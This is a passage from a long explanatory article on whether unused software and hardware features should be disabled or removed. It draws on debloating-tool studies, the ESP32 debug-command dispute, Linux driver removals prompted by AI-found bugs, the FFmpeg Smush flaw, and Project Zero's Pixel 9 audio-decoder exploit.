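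Xeno Kovah of the security company Dark Mentor, whom CNX Software quoted, made the same distinction. He said the commands are a vulnerability if the customer expects the controller to stay safe when a program on the host is compromised, but not if the customer trusts the host and the controller equally. Kovah also pointed out that chips from Broadcom, Cypress and Texas Instruments have similar commands. He considered this bad security design across the industry, but said that leaving a private interface undocumented did not make it a backdoor.

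#### Undocumented, reachable, malicious

Calling the commands a "backdoor" made three separate claims. The commands were undocumented, as Espressif acknowledged. They were reachable, but only from the chip itself or a connected host. There was no evidence for the third claim, that someone had put them there to be abused. Espressif (2025) said they were debug commands for developers, which fits what they do and that competitors have them too.

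Tarlogic was therefore right to withdraw the word. But when Espressif said that the commands posed no security risk by themselves, it left out what they could add to another attack. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, agreed in its notice *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module* that the commands were not a risk by themselves, but called them bad practice that made an attacker's work easier.

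Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (May 2025) announced software updates that disable the debug commands, and documentation for the company's other special commands. Espressif's newer chip series never had the debug commands, which suggests that the product did not need them. Existing devices benefit only if their manufacturers pass on the updates and their owners install them.

### What manufacturers would lose without test functions

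MITRE strongly discourages chicken bits in released products and says manufacturers should document every interface. If they include chicken bits anyway, they should disable them before sale. In MITRE's example, a device's startup code contains undocumented "special access features" meant only for analysing failures. Attackers copy the code, find the features and use them to read and change the device's memory.

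Test and debug functions have a legitimate purpose. Without them, a manufacturer could see that a chip was failing but often couldn't find out which part was responsible, and the same fault might affect thousands of other chips. If the manufacturer blows fuses to disable the debug port after factory testing, it can still find faults before sale, but it can't use the port to examine a chip that fails two years later in a customer's car.

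A debug port that requires a cryptographic key still lets engineers look for faults, but somebody could steal the key or find a flaw in the authentication. To limit the damage, MITRE suggests that the chip erase encryption keys and other sensitive data from its registers when it enters debug mode. Neither an engineer nor an attacker with a stolen key can then read the erased data through the port.

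## What removing unused code achieves

Software can be rebuilt without an unused function, whereas a chip's owner cannot remove an unused circuit. *Debloating* means removing code that a given use of a program does not need. Most large programs, including machine-learning software, contain such code. Deleting code is stronger than disabling it through a setting or a missing licence, because deleted code cannot be switched on again. However, it is hard to find out which code the owner can do without.

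### Shortening a small program

The Unix program mkdir creates directories (folders). Its -m option sets the permissions of a new directory, and its -p option also creates any missing parent directories. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, use it as an example of a program whose owner needs only -m. Debloating it takes three steps:

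1. **Decide what is needed.** The main function checks which options the user typed. If it finds -p, it sets a variable called create_parents to "true". An owner who never uses -p does not need that instruction.
2. **Cut the rest.** Without the instruction, create_parents is always "false", so any code that runs only when it is "true" can go. A function called make_path then has no callers left, so it can go too.
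3. **Check the result.** The owner runs the shortened program with -m and compares its behaviour with the original's, including its response to errors.

This reduced mkdir from 5,673 lines to 2,967.

### Why automatic tools cut too much or too little

Removing unused code by hand is slow, so developers have written tools to do it. To test eight of these tools, Bilal and colleagues first made an answer key. Two of the researchers independently shortened 11 programs by hand and agreed almost completely on which lines to keep, with an average agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

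*Tracing* tools run the program on test cases. Some keep the code that ran, and others delete pieces of code as long as the tests pass. *Analysis* tools examine the code without running it and keep any code they cannot show to be unused.

Tracing removes too much code because tests do not exercise everything a program needs. For example, mkdir has code that reports an error if the operating system fails to create a directory. To run that code, a test would have to cause the failure, perhaps by simulating a faulty disk. The test suites for these tools don't do this, so a tracing tool treats the code as unused.

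Analysis keeps too much code because programs often choose which function to call only while running. If a tool cannot determine which of 50 functions a call will reach, it has to keep all 50.

Bilal and colleagues scored four of the eight tools line by line on two kinds of mistake, the share of needed lines a tool removed and the share of unneeded lines it kept:

| Tool | Method | mkdir: needed lines removed | mkdir: unneeded lines kept | Average: needed lines removed | Average: unneeded lines kept |
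|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Tracing | 90% | 4% | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | Tracing | 67% | 8% | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Tracing | 58% | 41% | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Tracing with some analysis | 9% | 85% | 29% | 57% |

Blade therefore removed about 2,670 of the lines that mkdir should have kept:

0.90 × 2,967 ≈ 2,670

The researchers scored three analysis tools by function instead of by line. On average, these tools removed between 0% and 6% of the needed functions and kept between 66% and 85% of the unneeded ones. These percentages are not directly comparable with the line-based ones, because functions differ in length. The researchers did not score the eighth tool, RAZOR, because it works on compiled programs and they could not reliably match its output with the answer key.

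The worst result was 94%, for Blade on the text editor sed. The option under test runs a script, which can use almost any of sed's functions, so 92% of the program's code was needed. Few test suites would cover that much. The averages of 55% to 73% describe tracing more fairly, but they are still very high.

Some of the lines Blade removed protected the user. It removed the locks that stop two parts of sort, which puts lines of text in order, from changing the same list at once. Without these locks, faults may appear only under heavy load, long after the tests have passed. Blade also removed a check that makes rm, which deletes files, skip the entries for the current and parent directories. It then tested the altered rm, which deleted a directory of system programs from the container Blade was running in, and the process crashed.

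CovA failed in a different way on gzip, a compression program. It was supposed to produce a version that only decompressed files, but it left in part of the compression code. If a user tried to compress a file with this version, the leftover code deleted the original without writing a compressed copy. Like Knight Capital's Power Peg, it was a broken function that an ordinary request could trigger.

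The analysis tools mostly avoided these failures. The programs they produce are more likely to work but still contain most of the code that debloating was meant to remove.

### Code that never runs can still help an attacker

An attacker who exploits a memory error often wants the program to run new code. Modern systems make this harder by not executing memory that holds data. *Code-reuse attacks* get around this defence by using instructions already in the program.

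The attacker looks for *gadgets*, short sequences of instructions that end in a jump or a return. An attacker who controls where each jump or return leads can make the processor run one gadget after another, so that together they do something no programmer wrote. Gadgets can come from code that the program itself would never run, which is why Keaton counted dead code as a risk.

Some gadgets are not even instructions that the compiler meant to produce. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, so a processor that starts in the middle of one reads the same bytes differently. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, give an example from libcurl, a library for transferring files:

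| Where the processor starts | Bytes it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| First byte | 48 83 c4 18 5b 5d c3 | Adds 24 to one register, loads two others from memory, and returns |
| Fourth byte | 18 5b 5d c3 | Subtracts a register's value from a byte in memory, and returns |

Shorter programs usually contain fewer gadgets, so developers of debloating tools have often reported a lower gadget count as evidence of better security. Brown and Pande tested this claim on 21 debloated programs. They made 12 with their own tool, CARVE, by cutting four programs at three levels of severity, and the other nine with Chisel.

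The gadget count fell in all 21 cases, but in every case at least a third of the remaining gadgets were new, and in about half most of them were. When a developer deletes source code, the compiler may arrange the surrounding instructions differently. The new arrangement contains different gadgets, including some that appear only when the processor starts reading from the middle of an instruction.

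What an attacker can do with the gadgets matters more than how many there are. Brown and Pande sorted them by the operation they perform, such as addition or loading a value, and counted how many of the 11 kinds needed for a practical attack were available. Their results for chown, which changes the owner of a file, were as follows:

| Version of chown | Gadgets | Kinds available, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
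| Original | 502 | 3 |
| Shortened by Chisel | 175 | 3 |
| Shortened by CARVE | 373 | 5 |

CARVE removed about a quarter of the gadgets but left the attacker with more kinds of operation to choose from. Chisel removed almost two thirds but did not reduce the number of kinds. None of the three versions offered all 11 kinds, but the count excluded the shared libraries that a program loads when it starts, and an attacker can use gadgets from those too.

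One consistent benefit of debloating was that it changed or moved every remaining gadget in 19 of the 21 cases. A code-reuse attack relies on the exact locations of gadgets, so an attack built for the original program would fail on the debloated one until the attacker rebuilt it. This helps against attackers who reuse the same exploit on many machines, but less against an attacker who can get a copy of the debloated program.

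### A test of ten tools

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) applied ten tools to 20 programs. Ten programs were simple, six were of medium complexity, and four were complex, including the web server nginx. The researchers had created two of the tools, but this doesn't seem to have biased the results in their favour, since one of the two failed on every program.

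On the ten harder programs, only 22% of attempts produced a shortened version that could complete a performance test of the features it was supposed to keep. Across all 20 programs, 90 of the 200 attempts produced a version that passed. The researchers then compared the outputs of these versions with those of the originals on the same inputs, and found errors or crashes in 25. Another 39 still contained features that the tool should have removed. This left 26 successes, or 13% of all attempts.

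Twenty of the 26 successes came from two tools that remove only library functions the program can never call. This task is easier because it doesn't require information about which features the owner uses. The other eight tools produced the remaining six successes.

The tools also had little effect on gadgets. On average, most barely changed the range of operations available to an attacker, and one clearly widened it on the complex programs. The consistent improvements were that most tools made files smaller and that gadgets moved to different locations. Brown and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks and risks of current tools probably outweigh the benefits for most users.

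They chose not to count how many known vulnerabilities each tool removed, although other researchers often do. Installing a patch for a known vulnerability is usually easier and safer than debloating, and nobody can tell whether a tool has removed an unknown one. The count depends mainly on where the flaws are and which features the owner needs, so it is a poor measure of the tool's quality.

This is a good reason not to rank tools by the vulnerabilities they remove. But removal can still protect against unknown flaws, as leaving the heartbeat feature out of OpenSSL would have done, and past vulnerabilities can at least indicate which features are likely to contain more.

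### Leaving out or blocking whole features

Removing code in units that developers have already defined is safer than using a tool that deletes single lines, which can easily remove only part of a function. The Linux kernel, for example, has many build options that include or leave out an entire feature, such as a driver or a network protocol.

Distributions turn on many of these features by default, and each machine uses only some of them. *A Reliable and Practical Approach to Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (2018) describes a kernel flaw that attackers exploited through a request called perf_event_open. The web server Apache never made this request in the researchers' workload, so a server that ran only Apache would have been exposed through a function it didn't use. Many Linux machines were later exposed in the same way through AF_ALG.

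*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that chooses kernel configuration options automatically. The kernel records which of its code runs while a server does its normal work, and the tool then builds a kernel with only the features that code depends on. For realistic server uses, the paper reports that the attack surface, meaning the kernel code an attacker could reach, shrank by about half or more. This does not mean that the number of attacks would fall by the same proportion.

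The method relies on tracing, but it keeps or drops each feature whole, so a feature that stays keeps its error handling. It can still drop a feature that the server needs only occasionally, and the server may then fail, as did the machines that could not start without AF_ALG.

#### Browser features that websites rarely need

Web browsers let any website use functions such as vibrating a phone, drawing three-dimensional graphics or measuring time very precisely. In *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017) compared the risk of these functions with their usefulness. They grouped 1,392 functions in the Firefox browser into 74 published standards and tested what happened when they blocked each standard.

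To measure how useful each web standard was, the researchers selected up to 40 popular websites that used it. Two students independently visited each site twice, for a minute each time, first with a normal browser and then with the standard blocked. They counted a site as broken if they could no longer do what they had done on the first visit. The students agreed 97% of the time. More than 60% of the standards could be blocked individually with no noticeable effect, but blocking the standard for basic changes to a page's text and appearance would have broken an estimated 69% of popular sites.

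To measure risk, they used three indicators:

- the number of vulnerabilities that researchers had reported in each standard since 2010
- published academic attacks that relied on it
- the amount of code that existed only to support it

The academic attacks used precise timers more often than any other feature. Attacks in seven papers used them to get around the barriers that isolate websites from each other, for instance to learn what the user had open in another window. The timers worked as designed, so fixing bugs would not have stopped these attacks.

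Snyder and colleagues then blocked 15 of the 74 standards together. This closed off 52% of the code paths connected with past vulnerabilities and 50% of the code they had counted, and 94.7% of the tested websites still worked. Users could turn the blocked functions back on for sites they trusted.

The 52% covers only vulnerabilities in the 74 standards. The researchers had examined 1,513 Firefox vulnerabilities and traced 175 of them to these standards. The blocked standards would thus account for roughly 6% of the total:

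0.52 × 175 ÷ 1,513 ≈ 0.06

That is still a useful reduction in return for losing functions that most visitors never miss. But the students did not log in to any of the sites, so the tests may not have covered functions that members need, such as video chat.

The browser extension blocked functions without deleting their code. It replaced each one with a dummy that accepts any instruction and does nothing, so that the rest of the page could keep running. This could create a security problem, because a page that requested a random number for encryption from a dummy would get an empty result and might carry on anyway. The researchers therefore left the encryption functions switched on.

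#### Blocking functions that a vehicle does not need yet

Some functions are dangerous only at certain times. A drone needs to be able to switch off its motors after landing, but doing so in flight makes it crash. *RVDebloater* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a system that leaves all the code in place but changes which functions may run depending on the vehicle's current mode, such as automatic flight or landing.

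The system uses tracing or analysis to prepare a list of permitted functions for each mode. While the vehicle is running, a monitor checks calls whose destination the program looks up in memory, because an attacker may be able to change that destination. If the called function is not on the current mode's list, the monitor puts the vehicle into a fail-safe mode, in which it might land or return to its starting point.

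The two methods permitted very different numbers of functions. Of the 22,653 functions in the software for one type of drone, analysis permitted 13,520 for automatic flight and tracing permitted 2,869. Averaged over the vehicles and modes tested, analysis blocked 41% of functions and tracing blocked 85%. These percentages don't measure how likely the blocked functions were to contain flaws.

Tracing needed only ten practice missions; later missions called no function missing from the lists. No mission failed with either method, and the monitor added 3.9% to processor time on two real vehicles. Tracing did much better here than on ordinary programs, probably because a vehicle repeats the same few tasks. But the missions followed routes such as straight lines and circles, so they may have left out rare emergencies that require unusual functions. Salehi and Pattabiraman accept that tracing could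 miss such functions and offer analysis as the more cautious choice.

They also staged three attacks in which they inserted a memory error into the software, used it to take control, and called functions that stop or disarm the motors during a mission. All three succeeded on the unprotected vehicles, and the monitor blocked them all. However, the monitor also checks that each function returns to the place that called it, which is itself a defence against code reuse. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the lists from that of this check.

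These staged attacks are the closest any of the studies comes to counting prevented attacks. None of the studies tracks whether intruders break into debloated machines less often in ordinary use. Such a study would be difficult because a failed attack may leave no trace and nobody knows which undiscovered flaws were in the deleted code. The best evidence from real attacks is still that web servers hardened with Microsoft's checklists escaped Code Red, but their administrators had changed settings and switched off services rather than deleted code.

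### What the rules require

Security rules require organizations to limit unneeded functions, but generally don't specify how. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures for federal information systems. Its control CM-7, "Least Functionality", requires an organization to configure a system to provide only essential capabilities, and to prohibit or restrict unneeded functions, network ports, protocols, software and services. A stricter version adds regular reviews, after which the organization disables or removes whatever is unnecessary or insecure.

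MITRE gives similar advice in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. Mitigation M1042, "Disable or Remove Feature or Program", recommends removing unnecessary and potentially vulnerable software or denying access to it. M1042 is guidance, so an organization has to follow it only if a contract or another rule refers to it.

Both texts accept disabling as an alternative to removal. Disabling is sensible for a service that strangers could otherwise reach over a network, because it blocks their access. It offers less protection against an intruder who already has administrator privileges and can turn the feature on, as the Curly COMrades group did with Hyper-V. But debloating tools often break programs, so a rule that always required deletion could do more harm than good.

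The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks and, where the requirement applies, design and produce it to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces. They must also generally supply it with secure default settings. The Act sets no numerical limit on attack surface, so manufacturers and regulators have to judge how much is acceptable.

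The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 takes effect in stages. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and must limit attack surfaces from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then are subject to the second duty only if they are substantially modified afterwards, so older devices can stay in use with interfaces that nobody needs.

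## Do optional capabilities carry risk beyond their intended use?

NIST and MITRE advise organizations to disable or remove functions they do not need. The reasoning behind this advice has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Any feature may contain a flaw or serve a purpose that its designers did not intend.
2. Developers test a dormant feature less than other features, and owners watch it less.
3. Someone other than the owner can reach the feature or switch it on.
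4. The feature gives the owner no benefit to set against the risk.
5. Therefore somebody should remove the feature, not merely leave it off.

The argument goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protecting stored information from unauthorized use. Two of them bear on dormant features. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping a design "as simple and small as possible", as a set of slides about the paper, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, puts it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. *Fail-safe defaults* means a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it.

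Only economy of mechanism supports removing a feature. A feature that stays in the system can still satisfy the principle of fail-safe defaults if it is closed to outsiders. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The exit is almost never used, but bricking it up to keep burglars out would be a mistake.

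### Are unused features worse than used ones?

Any feature may contain a flaw, including those that people use every day. *On the Insecurity of Software Bloat* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes an essay arguing that companies ship too much code, most of which nobody has inspected. The essay adds that many attacks exploit faulty logic, which developers have made less progress in scanning for. Log4Shell is an example, since Log4j's lookups worked as their developers had intended.

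Some evidence suggests that rarely used features get less testing. Project Zero built an attack on Google's Pixel 9 phone that began with a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder, which handles formats that incoming messages almost never contain. As far as the researchers knew, Google's Pixel team did not *fuzz* this decoder, meaning feed it large amounts of malformed input to make it crash. One of the researchers found the flaw in less than two days, after the group had spent about three weeks preparing. But they thought fuzzing would probably have missed this flaw, so the example is better evidence that the decoder was neglected than that the neglect did harm.

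Some dormant code was heavily used for years, and its users found many of its bugs. Such code may be more reliable than a new feature that everybody uses. But that testing through use loses its value when somebody changes the surrounding code, as Knight Capital did with Power Peg.

### Howard's claim that a feature "cannot be attacked"

Howard wrote in 2003 that a feature that is not running by default "cannot be attacked". If so, there would be no security reason to remove a feature that is left off.

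Much unused code adds little risk. A *driver* is software that operates a particular piece of hardware, and a driver for a network card that isn't in the machine never receives network traffic, so a remote attacker gains nothing from a flaw in it. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs (entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities) fixed in each Linux release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI tools searched the code. Most were of lower priority, and many were in old or obscure drivers, so their impact was often minimal. These figures don't measure how many of the flaws an attacker could reach, but on any one machine, most flaws in unused code are probably unreachable.

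Attackers can sometimes reach a feature that isn't running, as Code Red and Copy Fail showed. Someone other than the owner may also be able to switch a feature on, as the 2017 flaw in Intel's AMT allowed.

Howard relied less on switching features off than the quotation suggests. He called it "defense in depth", meaning one layer of protection among several, and wanted developers to keep reviewing and testing the disabled features. One of his main examples was the Windows Server 2003 web server, which Microsoft no longer installed by default. That is closer to removing a component than to switching it off.

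Howard's claim therefore holds if the attacker cannot start the feature, which has to be checked separately for a stranger on the network, a user of the machine and an intruder with administrator rights. An intruder with full control may not need the dormant feature, though the one PLATINUM used did something that added software could not.

### What an owner loses when a feature goes

A feature that seems unused may still have users. In April 2026, Andrew Lunn, who helps maintain the Linux kernel's networking code, proposed 18 sets of changes that would delete 27,646 lines of old network drivers. Most of the drivers were for cards that fit the ISA or PCMCIA slots in old desktop PCs and laptops. Lunn (2026), in *Remove a number of ISA and PCMCIA Ethernet drivers*, explained that the drivers had caused little work until newcomers with AI tools and fuzzers started finding faults in them. He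 thought it unlikely that anyone still used the cards.

Just over an hour later, Byron Stanoszek replied that he used one of the drivers, 3c59x, on several hundred industrial PCs. Its cards fitted PCI slots, a later type, and still worked in new machines. Lunn suggested that he stay on Linux 6.18, which was due to receive fixes until December 2028. Stanoszek answered that this had not worked in the past, because when a PC broke down, the customer moved its old cards into a new one, whose graphics often needed a newer kernel.

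Lunn took 3c59x off the list, although Stanoszek had declined to maintain the driver. Lunn sent a revised proposal with 15 sets of changes on April 22, and Kicinski accepted it into the networking code in *Merge branch 'remove-a-number-of-isa-and-pcmcia-ethernet-drivers'*. Torvalds merged it on April 23, two days after the original proposal, according to Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers* (2026). The same merge removed the kernel's support for ISDN (an old digital telephone service), amateur radio and some other old networking technology. These removals cut 138,161 lines of code from Linux 7.1.

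Two days is very little time to find out who needs a driver. Stanoszek saw the proposal, but he updates his machines only about once a year. Someone who updates as rarely and does not follow kernel development would have noticed much later. Daniel Palmer, another developer, asked for more time. For years he had thought he was the only person using the kernel's code for the 68000, a 1979 processor, until a stranger asked him to fix a bug in it.

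Removing source code is at least reversible. Lunn deleted the drivers one at a time so that a volunteer could restore any of them, and Kicinski suggested that enthusiasts keep old drivers as separate modules outside the kernel. Removal is therefore more reasonable for a feature whose owner can wait for it to be restored than for an emergency function that has to work immediately.

#### Dormant protections

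Some dormant features protect the owner, so leaving them off makes the system less secure. Pixel phones since the Pixel 8, for example, have supported *memory tagging*. The hardware gives each small block of memory a tag, and a program needs a reference with the same tag to use that block. If an attack makes the program read or write the wrong block, the tags will probably differ, and the phone can stop the program.

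According to Project Zero, Google enabled this protection only for people who chose the phone's Advanced Protection mode. Everyone else had paid for hardware that could protect them but went unused. Apple had recently introduced a similar protection on its new devices, even though it cost money and slowed them down.

Memory tagging would probably not have stopped attackers from exploiting the Dolby flaw, because the decoder manages its own memory. Tagging could have hindered the second part of Project Zero's attack, which exploited a flaw in a driver to take over the kernel.

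Two other protections were also missing or ineffective on the Pixel 9. One was a filter that limits what the audio decoding process can ask of the kernel. Android's public source code includes the filter, but the phone didn't have it. The other places the kernel at an unpredictable address in memory, and a problem known since 2016 made it ineffective on Pixel phones. Project Zero spent about eight person-weeks exploiting the decoder and three on a basic exploit for the driver. It estimated that the filter would have added at least a month and the unpredictable address about six weeks. Counting a month as four weeks, the work would have nearly doubled:

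8 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 21 weeks, instead of 11

Removing unused features makes sense when they accept input or act on it, but removing all of them would be a mistake, because it would take memory tagging off most Pixel phones. When a feature mainly blocks attacks, it is better to ask why it is off and whether the reason (usually speed, cost or compatibility) justifies the risk of leaving it off.

### How much does removal add to switching off?

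Suppose a product has 40 optional features, of which the owner uses 10. Each feature has a 2% chance per year of letting an attacker in, and the features are independent. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one feature lets an attacker in during the year is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Now suppose the owner disables the 30 unused features, which cuts the yearly chance for each of them to 0.2%:

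1 − (0.98¹⁰ × 0.998³⁰) ≈ 23%

If the owner removes the 30 features instead, only the 10 used ones still count:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Removing the features lowers the risk by 37 percentage points, and disabling them lowers it by 32. The extra 5 points may not be worth it if removing the features breaks the product, as most of the debloating tools often did.

The owner might do better to work on the other 10 features than to disable the 30 unused ones. Halving the yearly risk of each of the 10 to 1%, for example by installing patches sooner, would lower the total from 23% to 15%, while disabling the 30 would lower it to 18%.

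The result depends heavily on how well the off switch works:

| What disabling does to the 30 unused features | Yearly risk if disabled | Yearly risk if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes them impossible to attack, as Howard claimed | 18% | 18% |
| Cuts the risk of each to 0.2% | 23% | 18% |
| Cuts the risk of each to 0.2%, but in one year out of five an update has turned them all back on | 30% | 18% |
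| Cuts the risk of each only to 1% | 40% | 18% |

The update in the third row resembles how Windows restored the file extension mappings that Code Red exploited. If disabling a feature through a setting is that unreliable, removing the feature is worth considerably more than 5 points.

Features are also rarely independent. Suppose the 40 features form eight groups of five, and each group relies on one shared component. A flaw in the component exposes all five features, and each component has a 2% yearly chance of letting an attacker in. The total risk is then much lower than before:

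1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

The security gained by removing 30 features now depends on which ones the owner removes. If the 10 remaining features belong to just two groups, the owner can remove six components, and the risk falls to 4%. If at least one feature remains in every group, all eight components have to stay, and the risk is still 15% even though three quarters of the features are gone.

This is a reason to remove whole components rather than trim the list of functions the owner sees. Removing them also fits another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *least common mechanism*, which is to minimize shared subsystems.

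### Does obscurity still protect unused code?

Finding a flaw in code that hardly anyone read used to take an attacker skill and patience. Howard thought attackers were unlikely to bother with a product that few people used. He did not apply this reasoning to an unpopular feature that was on by default, because it gave attackers many machines to target.

AI has made the search much cheaper. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, included an example in his 2026 slides. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, describes a case in which AI tools examined 200 targets in three days for $10,000 and produced 108 verified critical findings. That comes to about $93 each:

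$10,000 ÷ 108 ≈ $93

He attributes the case only to "someone", so it is an anecdote. But even at ten times the reported cost, reading through an old decoder's code would be cheap for a criminal group.

The slides also report that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2026. A negative figure presumably means that attacks start before the flaw is public. Owners can't rely on patching in time to stop such attacks, and are safer if the feature is absent or attackers can't reach it.

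Kroah-Hartman says the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time. This matters more to maintainers, who have to investigate a report before they know it is wrong, than to attackers, who can test a finding and discard it if it fails.

An attacker who can easily search code for errors still needs a way to reach that code. An AI tool can find an error in the driver for a 1990s network card, but the attacker cannot exploit it on a machine without the card.

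#### The FFmpeg dispute

FFmpeg is a free library for handling audio and video, used in Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and many other products. In 2025, Google's AI tool Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format from the game company LucasArts. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that the flaw concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game.

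Niedermayer (2025), in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, submitted a fix dated August 21 that credited Big Sleep. In late October, FFmpeg's developers complained publicly, asking whether it was fair for enormously rich companies to search volunteers' code with AI and then expect the volunteers to fix what they found. They also objected to Google's deadline. Within a week of reporting a vulnerability, Google announces that it has found one, and a 90-day disclosure period runs whether or not a patch exists.

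The maintainers had a reasonable complaint about the work, but the format's age is a poor guide to the risk. The sender of a video chooses its format, so the recipient doesn't need to own a 1995 game. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* warns that a file can trigger the flaw when a program just checks whether the file is in the Smush format. The file could make the decoder write to memory it had already released. OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10 but classes the attack as complex.

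Ubuntu says it left the Smush decoder unfixed in six releases, including the long-term support release 24.04, because the changes were too intrusive. A distribution that had left out the decoder would have had nothing to fix, and very few of its users would have noticed that it was missing.

#### The VME driver

The Linux developers responded to a similar stream of reports by deleting the code. On November 27, 2026, Torvalds approved removing the kernel's last support for VME, a standard from the early 1980s for connecting computer components. According to Gerke's *Linux entfernt Treiber für Industrie- und Militärhardware*, VME was used mainly in industrial automation, measuring equipment and military computers. The change removed 8,931 lines of code, settings and documentation.

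Kroah-Hartman had asked for the driver's removal. He said that nobody used it any more and that language models kept searching it for security holes, so deleting it would save everyone time. Clubic points out that he did not say how many reports there were or indicate how many were correct.

The driver had no maintainer, and since 2022 it had been in *staging*, the part of the kernel for drivers that do not meet its normal standards. According to iXBT's *Разработчики Linux удалили почти 9000 строк кода* (2026), developers took it out of linux-next, a version for testing upcoming changes, before the final removal, and nobody reported a problem. This is weak evidence that the driver had no users, because people with industrial or military equipment are unlikely to run test kernels. In an earlier request that Torvalds merged for Linux 6.12, Kroah-Hartman had described the driver as "code that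 people rely on".

#### Real risk or wasted time?

AI seems to have exposed an existing risk in FFmpeg, where a stranger could supply the file that reached the decoder. With the VME driver and most of the old network drivers, it seems mainly to have made maintainers spend time on code that nobody runs. Those drivers do little or nothing on a machine without the hardware, so deleting them probably prevented few attacks.

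John Paul Adrian Glaubitz, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, told Lunn to ignore the reports. He expected them to decrease once the senders realized that developers would not fix everything. But somebody has to read a report to know which code it concerns and whether an attacker can reach it. Copy Fail was also in code that almost nobody used, and ignoring that report would have been a serious mistake.

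Finn Thain objected that AI can help fix faults as well as find them, and that it made little sense to remove a driver over faults that no user had noticed. But few developers have the old hardware to test a fix. Lunn expected newcomers to submit AI-generated changes that they could not judge themselves, while maintainers gave old drivers less attention. He expected some bad changes to get through and make a driver that had been stable for years less reliable. He had found only two fixes to the 3c59x driver since the end of 2016.

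Linux Magazine reports that Kroah-Hartman rejects AI-generated patches for staging drivers unless the sender has tested them on the actual hardware. He said at least a third of the models' results were wrong or harmful. The rule can help protect drivers from bad repairs without deleting any code, but it doesn't reduce the number of reports developers have to read.

The five-step argument leaves out maintainers' time. Unused code takes up that time even if no attacker can reach it, which leaves less for code that attackers can reach. Linux kernel developers already had a heavy load of security reports. In May 2026, Torvalds warned that AI-generated reports, many of them duplicates, had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. In early November, OpenAI announced that its models had found nearly 1,000 flaws in the kernel. On November 29, two days after the VME removal, the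 kernel developers asked first-time reporters to send a single report and wait for a reply before sending more.

This is a good reason to remove the VME driver if it has no users. But Clubic notes that companies with old equipment may have to maintain a driver themselves, replace hardware that still works or stay on an old kernel. An old kernel eventually stops receiving security fixes, including fixes for the features those companies use every day.

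## How AI features and AI software expose code that was idle

A remote attacker cannot reach an old network driver until somebody installs the card it operates. Other idle code can become reachable when a developer working on something else adds a feature that passes input to it. The old code still has any flaws it had before.

Suppose a phone has ten audio decoders, and the owner's friends send messages in only two formats. A stranger who wants to attack one of the other eight decoders has to persuade the owner to play a file. Then an update makes the phone transcribe every audio message on arrival. The stranger can now reach all ten decoders just by sending messages, although the decoders' code hasn't changed.

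### Automatic transcription on the Pixel 9

Google Messages, an Android messaging app, decodes and transcribes audio messages before the recipient opens them. Project Zero pointed out in January 2026 that this and similar AI features had exposed audio decoders to zero-click attacks on most Android phones. On the Pixel 9, a second process also decodes incoming audio, apparently to make messages searchable.

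Both processes use every decoder on the phone, including the Dolby Unified Decoder, which Dolby supplies to most phone makers as compiled code. It handles Dolby Digital and Dolby Digital Plus, formats used mostly for films and television. Android phones can't record in these formats, so voice messages almost never use them.

Phone makers and other security specialists had doubted that anyone could exploit a flaw in such a decoder on a modern phone. In response, Project Zero built a complete attack on the Pixel 9 that needed only two flaws.

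#### The decoder and the driver

A Dolby Digital Plus file can carry extra data alongside the sound, and it records the length of each piece. The format sets no upper limit on that length. The decoder adds a small allowance to the recorded length, rounds the total up to a multiple of eight and reserves that many bytes of memory. If the total is one of the seven largest numbers that 64 bits can hold, rounding it up exceeds the maximum and the result wraps around to near zero. The decoder then reserves only a few bytes but still uses the full recorded length when it copies the data.

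As with the counting error in FORCEDENTRY, copying everything would crash the program. The decoder stops at the end of the extra data, though, so the attacker can choose how much neighbouring memory to overwrite. Android places data at partly unpredictable addresses, so an attempt worked only one time in 16. But the decoding process restarted about three seconds after each crash, and an attacker could keep sending messages until one worked.

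This gave the researchers control of the decoding process, which Android runs in a sandbox. To escape it, they used a driver called BigWave, which operates the part of the Pixel's chip that speeds up AV1 video decoding. The sandbox lets media decoders use the driver, including the Dolby process, which handles only sound and had no need for it.

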